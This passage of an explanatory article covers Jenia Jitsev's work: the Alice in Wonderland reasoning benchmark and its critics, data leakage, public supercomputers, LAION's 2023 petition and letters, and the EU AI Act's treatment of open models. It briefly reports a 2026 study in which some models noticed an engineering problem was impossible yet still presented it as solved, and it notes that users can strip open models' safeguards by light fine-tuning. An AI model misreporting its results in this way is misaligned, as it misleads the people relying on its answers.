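| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 0.700 | 0.945 | 0.537 |
| o1-mini | 0.636 | 0.900 | 0.529 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.003 |

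DeepSeek-R1 solved 97 per cent of the advanced problems but only 59 per cent of the AIW Friends questions, and its success rate varied strongly with the numbers in the question. The model with the best AIW Friends score in the table, s1.1-32B, was trained on only about 1,000 worked solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. Guessing between M and M + 1 would score far higher than 0.003, so the model with that score was probably misreading the question in the same way nearly every time.

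The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the reasoning models with strong fluctuations, but its main results describe the fluctuations of o3-mini and o1-preview as weak, with both models averaging above 0.7 across the three newer problems. Both descriptions have some support, because the results depend on the question. On a harder puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, o3-mini fell from above 0.9 with one number to below 0.1 with another, and o1-preview fell from above 0.8 to below 0.6. But o1-preview solved another puzzle, about cousins, almost every time.

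For these two models, then, the evidence of a serious weakness comes mainly from one puzzle. The authors add, correctly, that they cannot exclude leakage for models with closed data. But this makes their position hard to test, because they count a low score as evidence of a deficit, while a high score from a closed model may only mean that the question was in its training data.

### How strong are the objections?

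An obvious objection is that the question is ambiguous, since the answer M + 1 assumes that all the children have the same parents, and a half-brother could have other sisters. This might lower a model's average, but it can't easily explain why the model follows the ordinary reading with one pair of numbers and not with another. AIW Friends also explicitly rules out the ambiguity, and accuracy still swung with the numbers.

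Ambiguity is a bigger problem for AIW+, the harder question about cousins. An early version said that Alice had three sisters but didn't rule out brothers, who would change the count. *Reasoning with Graphs* (2025), a paper on a different prompting method, added a sentence to the question saying that Alice's parents had no other children, and GPT-4o still got it wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues later removed the same ambiguity by giving the total number of siblings. Their revised question still says that an uncle has two sons but not whether he also has daughters.

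Nobody measured how well people do on the problem. The paper describes it as easy for adults and "arguably even children", and The Decoder's *Even the most capable LLMs fail at simple logic task* went further, with a headline about a task "that kids can solve". That is probably right for most people who take their time, but a hurried adult could easily forget to count Alice. A test with a hundred volunteers would have been cheap and would have shown how much of the error rate is specific to machines.

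"Alice in Wonderland" lists the lack of variety in its test questions as a key limitation. Jitsev and colleagues used only four pairs of numbers at first and later six, and they chose the original four after trying many combinations and noticing that success rates varied. Some versions also mention brothers first and others sisters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of word order from the effect of the numbers. Neither should matter to a model that understands the question, but it would be useful to know which did.

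In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a broader test, using variations of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nezhurina and colleagues compared the results and found that GPT-4o's success rate varied by only 0.07 on those problems, compared with 0.67 on AIW. They suspect that GSM8K had leaked into training data. AIW may also be unusually tricky, since they had set out to find a simple question that models would get wrong.

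Even if the most dramatic numbers depend on the Alice problem, other studies find the same kind of weakness with different questions. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, conclude that models rely heavily on superficial cues and cope badly with changes in irrelevant wording. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning, a method common in reasoning models, did poorly on counterfactual versions of problems despite strong benchmark scores.

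### From "breakdown" to "deficits"

The first version of *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) made a bigger claim. It announced a "complete reasoning breakdown" in its title and called models with insufficient basic reasoning "inherently unsafe". The German technology site heise, in *Reasoning Fail*, took the paper as proof that current models are "simply not good at logical thinking".

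The 2024 paper's text was more cautious than its title. Larger models sometimes gave correct answers with fully correct explanations, which the authors thought could not happen by accident. They therefore hypothesised that reasoning abilities were "latently present" but that models could not use them reliably. In Helmholtz's July 2024 press release, *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown*, Jitsev called for more research into how and why reasoning breaks down on such easy problems.

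A workshop version of *Alice in Wonderland* replaced "breakdown" in the title with "severe generalization and basic reasoning deficits". The final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026, mentions only generalization deficits in its title. This describes the evidence better, because a model that gets the problem right with some numbers and wrong with others is inconsistent, whereas one that always answered M would have failed to reason about it. The final paper still claims too much in places. In its impact statement, the team denies that current models are capable of "strong generalization and robust reasoning", though o1-preview had solved several of the team's own puzzles almost every time.

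Jitsev was never generally sceptical about large models. In the 2023 interview published by Helmholtz, he said that the new abilities of large models can appear suddenly, and that such models can carry out new tasks zero-shot. The AIW results mostly fit this view, since the best scores came from large models. (Some of the suddenness may come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, which can turn a gradual improvement into a jump.)

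*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same data, treating AIW as evidence of an architectural limit. It argues that models cannot reliably move Alice from one role to another. But DeepSeek-R1, built from DeepSeek-V3 by further training, far outperformed DeepSeek-V3 on the newer AIW questions. If training alone can make that much difference, the architecture is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

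Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to the word "reasoning" and describes a language model as a function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A perfectly consistent model would give the same probabilities for two logically equivalent prompts, so the distance between the two sets of probabilities measures the model's inconsistency. On this view, tests like AIW measure only how stable the function is. That seems right as a description of the experiment, but the result is no less important, because anyone who relies on a model's answers needs them to be stable, whether or not the process is called reasoning.

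### Mathematics in 2026

Language models have since done serious mathematics, which would have been hard to predict from the AIW results. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The AI model Fable also helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the counterexample that July in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

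This doesn't refute the narrower claim about consistency. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard the failures, especially when a computer can check each attempt. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 published solutions or progress on 372 of them. That success rate of about 9 per cent is very high for open research problems but would be far too low for questions about siblings. AIW measures how often a model gets an easy question right, and a list of famous theorems is little evidence of how often it does.

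Nobody seems to have published AIW results for a 2026 model. The models in the paper all date from 2025 or earlier. The closest recent evidence is *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), which tested current models on engineering problems and on altered versions with no valid solution. In the two main comparisons between an older and a newer model, the newer one rejected more of the impossible versions in all five designs tested. But models sometimes noticed the flaw and still presented the problem as solved.

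Running the original AIW questions on today's models would reveal little, because the questions and thousands of answers have been public since 2024. Jitsev and colleagues recommend benchmarks built from templates, with fresh numbers each time, partly to protect against leakage. Their experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that fresh numbers are not enough, since training on the template raised the model's score on nearly every version. A new test would need templates that its makers keep private until they have run the models.

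## Why does Jitsev want public supercomputers and lighter rules for open models?

Repeating a company's training run requires a big enough computer, and Jitsev does not think public research has one. In April 2023 he argued that AI research becomes exciting at the scale of Google's and Meta's laboratories, which only very large machines make possible, as Hahn reported in *Open-source AI*, an article for heise. Even the public supercomputers he had applied to use were too small by that standard. He therefore considered it absolutely necessary to build larger ones with public money, as the only way to keep the research independent and transparent.

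He was right about the size. JUWELS, the supercomputer at Jülich, had a little over 4,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. An A100 performs at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a large run does well to reach 40 per cent of that. Hahn mentions leaked plans by Anthropic for a model that would take about 10^25 operations. On JUWELS, that comes to

10^25 / (4,000 × 0.4 × 3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^7 seconds

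or nearly eight months, with no time left for any other scientist. With 100,000 of the same chips it would take about nine days.

The case for public money is less clear because a company did support LAION. Stability AI gave it time on a cluster about as large as JUWELS, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, donated between $9,000 and $10,000 towards server costs, according to *LAION Roars*. But Stability AI had its own reasons to help, since it trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, and LAION had no claim on the cluster if those reasons went away. The drawback of public machines is that Jitsev and colleagues had to apply for time on JUWELS and on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States, and compete with every other field of science.

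### The 2023 petition

On 29 March 2023, a week after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, LAION launched a petition for a public alternative. The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation* lists Schuhmann, Huu Nguyen, Robert Kaczmarczyk and Jitsev as the petition's authors.

The petition *Securing Our Digital Future* (openPetition, 2023) asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a joint facility with at least 100,000 accelerators, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Machine-learning and supercomputing researchers would run it, and democratically elected institutions would oversee it. Its main task would be to train open models of GPT-4's class and let researchers see the training data. It would also have safety laboratories, with graded security levels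 like those in biology, where experts could study dangerous developments and prepare countermeasures.

The petition calls slowing AI research "misguided", out of fear that companies or states would continue in secret while public researchers lost the chance to examine advanced systems. That worry is reasonable if nobody enforces the pause, but weaker if there are inspections, since a computer with tens of thousands of accelerators is hard to hide. The plan also includes both open release and graded security, which would conflict at some point. The petition does not explain what should happen if the facility trained a model that its own safety laboratories judged too dangerous to publish.

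Schuhmann was blunter in an interview with Smith (2023), *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, where he called a legislated slowdown "a lost battle" and put the cost of the supercomputer at $1–5 billion. Only Schuhmann made those remarks. Jitsev did put his name to the petition, which rejects a pause, but it doesn't estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, so it doesn't show how he views that risk.

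Several well-known researchers backed the plan, including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Kristian Kersting. So did David Ha, head of strategy at Stability AI, which had an obvious interest in open models. Alek Tarkowski of the think tank Open Future wrote in its *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) that he liked the idea that governments could build AI as well as regulate it.

The petition drew less interest from the public, collecting 3,627 signatures against a goal of 10,000. openPetition lists it as failed because the organisers never submitted it, but the same page gives a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection was due to end.

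### What Europe has built since

No CERN for AI exists, but Europe has bought a much bigger computer and plans several more. The computer, JUPITER, opened in September 2025 at Jülich, where Jitsev works. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs, a quarter of what the petition asked for, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Europe’s AI Booster*. An attached service, the JUPITER AI Factory, helps start-ups, larger companies, researchers and public bodies use it.

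Counting chips understates the progress because newer chips are faster. *Consortium kick-off for the JUPITER AI Factory* reports that JUPITER can in theory perform more than 4 × 10^19 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of that speed, the 10^25-operation model would take about a week to train. But no single project is likely to get the whole machine for a week, and the companies have bought faster chips too. Holger Hoos, a professor at Aachen who signed one of LAION's letters, called the AI Factory "an important milestone, but it is not enough".

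The EU's planned AI gigafactories are closer to the petition's size. The call for tenders, which opened on 30 July 2026, covers up to seven sites. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together the seven would have at least 600,000, six times what LAION wanted, but split across sites with separate operators. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, so only the top of Schuhmann's range was realistic.

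| | The petition | JUPITER | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | At least 100,000 | About 24,000 | At least 75,000 or 100,000 per site |
| Operator | Research experts, with elected institutions overseeing them | Public research centre | Consortia led by industry |
| Funding | Participating states | EU and German public money | Mostly private |
| Access | Researchers and institutions worldwide | European research, business and public bodies | Commercial customers worldwide, with a share for public buyers |

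Governance is the biggest departure. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and member states will not pay for construction but promise to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's purchases are capped at 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. If both paid 17 per cent and received time in proportion, the public could use about 34,000 accelerators at a site of 100,000, more than JUPITER has in total. However, only €1 billion of EU money is firm so far, and the rest depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed.

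The private operators have to find customers for everything else, and the tender allows large global cloud companies to be among the main ones. Open Future points out that these customers are likely to include the companies whose dominance the programme should reduce. This may still be a sensible way to finance a data centre, but it is very different from CERN. The summary of the call by EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, also lists no requirement to release models openly (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

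The gigafactory programme is running late. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the November deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Bidders often wait until the last minute, so the lack of bids is weaker evidence of indifference than it sounds. In November, Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). EuroHPC JU has since extended one part of the call, covering up to four projects, to February 2027 so that governments can finish their budget procedures.

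OpenEuroLLM, a project to build language models for all the official EU languages, comes closest to the use the petition proposed for the computers. Its 20 partners include Jülich, and its budget is €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. It promises to make its models fully open, and it worked with LAION on the MixtureVitae text dataset.

OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it received over 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers in December 2025. That is about four times what the openMaMMUT comparison used, and roughly what all of JUPITER's GPUs provide in 17 days. Even so, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), project leader Jan Hajič named compute for the final models as a significant remaining challenge. The next planned release was a model with 8 billion parameters, well short of the GPT-4 replica that LAION had in mind.

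Jitsev's scaling research slightly weakens the case for a giant machine, because it lets scientists answer many questions on the computers they already have, though they can't study a frontier model's abilities that way. Open Future also questions the assumption that European researchers and companies will need computing sites this large at all. Jitsev might benefit more from reliable access to a large part of JUPITER than from a gigafactory where public users hold a minority share.

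### The letters to the European Parliament

More compute would not help much if the law made it impractical to publish the results. LAION therefore wrote to the European Parliament in April 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Jitsev signed as a supporter, alongside Schmidhuber, the German AI Association and the European research network ELLIS.

LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* gives three reasons to protect open-source AI:

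- **Safety:** researchers and authorities can audit a model, find risks and develop countermeasures.
- **Competition:** smaller companies can build on open models and need not rely on a few large suppliers.
- **Security:** organisations can adapt a model without sending sensitive data to another company.

LAION feared that the Act would treat every foundation model as high-risk. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so heavy rules could protect them from open competitors. LAION also warned in the letter that Europe might become permanently dependent on foreign technology.

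The letter asks that open-source developers be able to comply with the Act at reasonable cost, with exemptions from rules meant for closed commercial services. It also asks for requirements proportional to a model's actual risk, and for the EU to build large public computing facilities, where researchers could also test the highest-risk systems under strong security. The letter does not oppose regulation as such, and its signatories say they welcome oversight.

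A second letter, LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (September 2023), went further and called on the EU to regulate AI's applications rather than the underlying technology. Jitsev and Nezhurina both supported it. (LAION's page seems to have swapped their descriptions, since it lists Nezhurina as co-founder and scientific lead.) Yann LeCun also supported the letter. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had been releasing the weights of its Llama models.

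One argument for regulating applications is that the same image model can sort holiday photographs or monitor a crowd, and its developer may never learn who downloaded it. But some problems arise before anyone builds an application, as LAION found when links to abuse material turned up in its dataset. Zuzanna Warso argued in Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) that some risks of foundation models need attention during research and development, even though Open Future had supported LAION's petition.

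### What the AI Act requires of open models

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gave LAION much of what it had asked for. The Act does not treat every foundation model as high-risk. Developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market must normally keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use, need only the copyright policy and the summary.

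This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are public. All these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the rules with fines from August 2026.

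The threshold is far above the compute used in Jitsev's published work. Most runs in the openMaMMUT comparison used less than 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the limit. A public replica of GPT-4 would probably have crossed it, so the facility in the petition would have had to follow the stricter rules. Those rules seem right for a model of that size, and the petition's proposed safety laboratories could have done much of the testing.

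The Act is also more lenient toward open-weight models than LAION's April letter was. The letter defined an open-source release as one that includes data and training code, but the Act requires neither. For someone with Jitsev's priorities, this leniency is rather odd, because a company can claim the exemption and still leave outsiders unable to repeat its training. The public summary of training content helps a little, but nobody can search it for a leaked benchmark question.

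*Europe and Open Source AI*, a report published in August 2026, suggests using public money to correct this. It recommends that the EU fund only models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and reward developers who disclose more. Even under that definition, developers can provide detailed information about their training data if the data itself is not available.

### Does openness make AI safer?

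LAION's September letter claims that open-source AI is more secure than closed AI, and uses the Linux operating system as its example. Many people can read Linux's code, and when one of them finds a flaw, the developers publish a fix.

The comparison does not hold for large models. Nobody can find a flaw by reading billions of parameters, as a programmer can by reading code, and a developer who publishes a safer version cannot make anyone delete the old one. The think tank CFG stresses this difference in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, arguing that released weights cannot be recalled and that users can remove a model's safeguards with minimal effort. Often they need only train it a little further on examples of the behaviour its makers tried to prevent. CFG adds that thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate.

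The best open-weight models in late 2026 were only a few months behind the best closed ones. If someone uses a closed model to plan an attack, its developer can watch for misuse and cut off the user. That protection matters much less once an open model catches up, because the attacker can run it at home. Jitsev wants everyone to have open models as capable as the companies' models, which would shorten the delay further.

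Supporters of openness reply that secrecy is dangerous too. In an interview with SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, Allison Duettmann argued for keeping power distributed enough that someone outside a laboratory can credibly object. Duettmann considers "high capability paired with low transparency" the riskiest combination. Jitsev's work gives some support to the argument that openness allows outside audits, since outsiders could search LAION-5B for links to abuse material but had no way to check whether Claude's training data contained the Alice question.

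Both examples concern training data, but CFG's objection concerns weights. A company could let independent researchers search its data without publishing a model that anyone can modify. It could also give auditors access to the weights on a secure computer. Neither arrangement would satisfy Jitsev completely, because the company would choose the auditors and no outsider could repeat the training. A public body could choose the auditors instead, which is close to the role the petition gave its safety laboratories.

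The risk also depends heavily on the model. Publishing another CLIP model adds little to what a malicious user can already do, and it lets researchers check claims such as SigLIP's. Publishing the weights of a frontier model that can find software vulnerabilities or help design a pathogen is riskier, and openness about the training data does not make it safe. Europe has limited influence here because Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen dominate the open-weight field, as CFG notes. Strict rules for European laboratories would not remove the copies of those models that people have already downloaded, but they might keep a European laboratory from being the first to release a more dangerous model.
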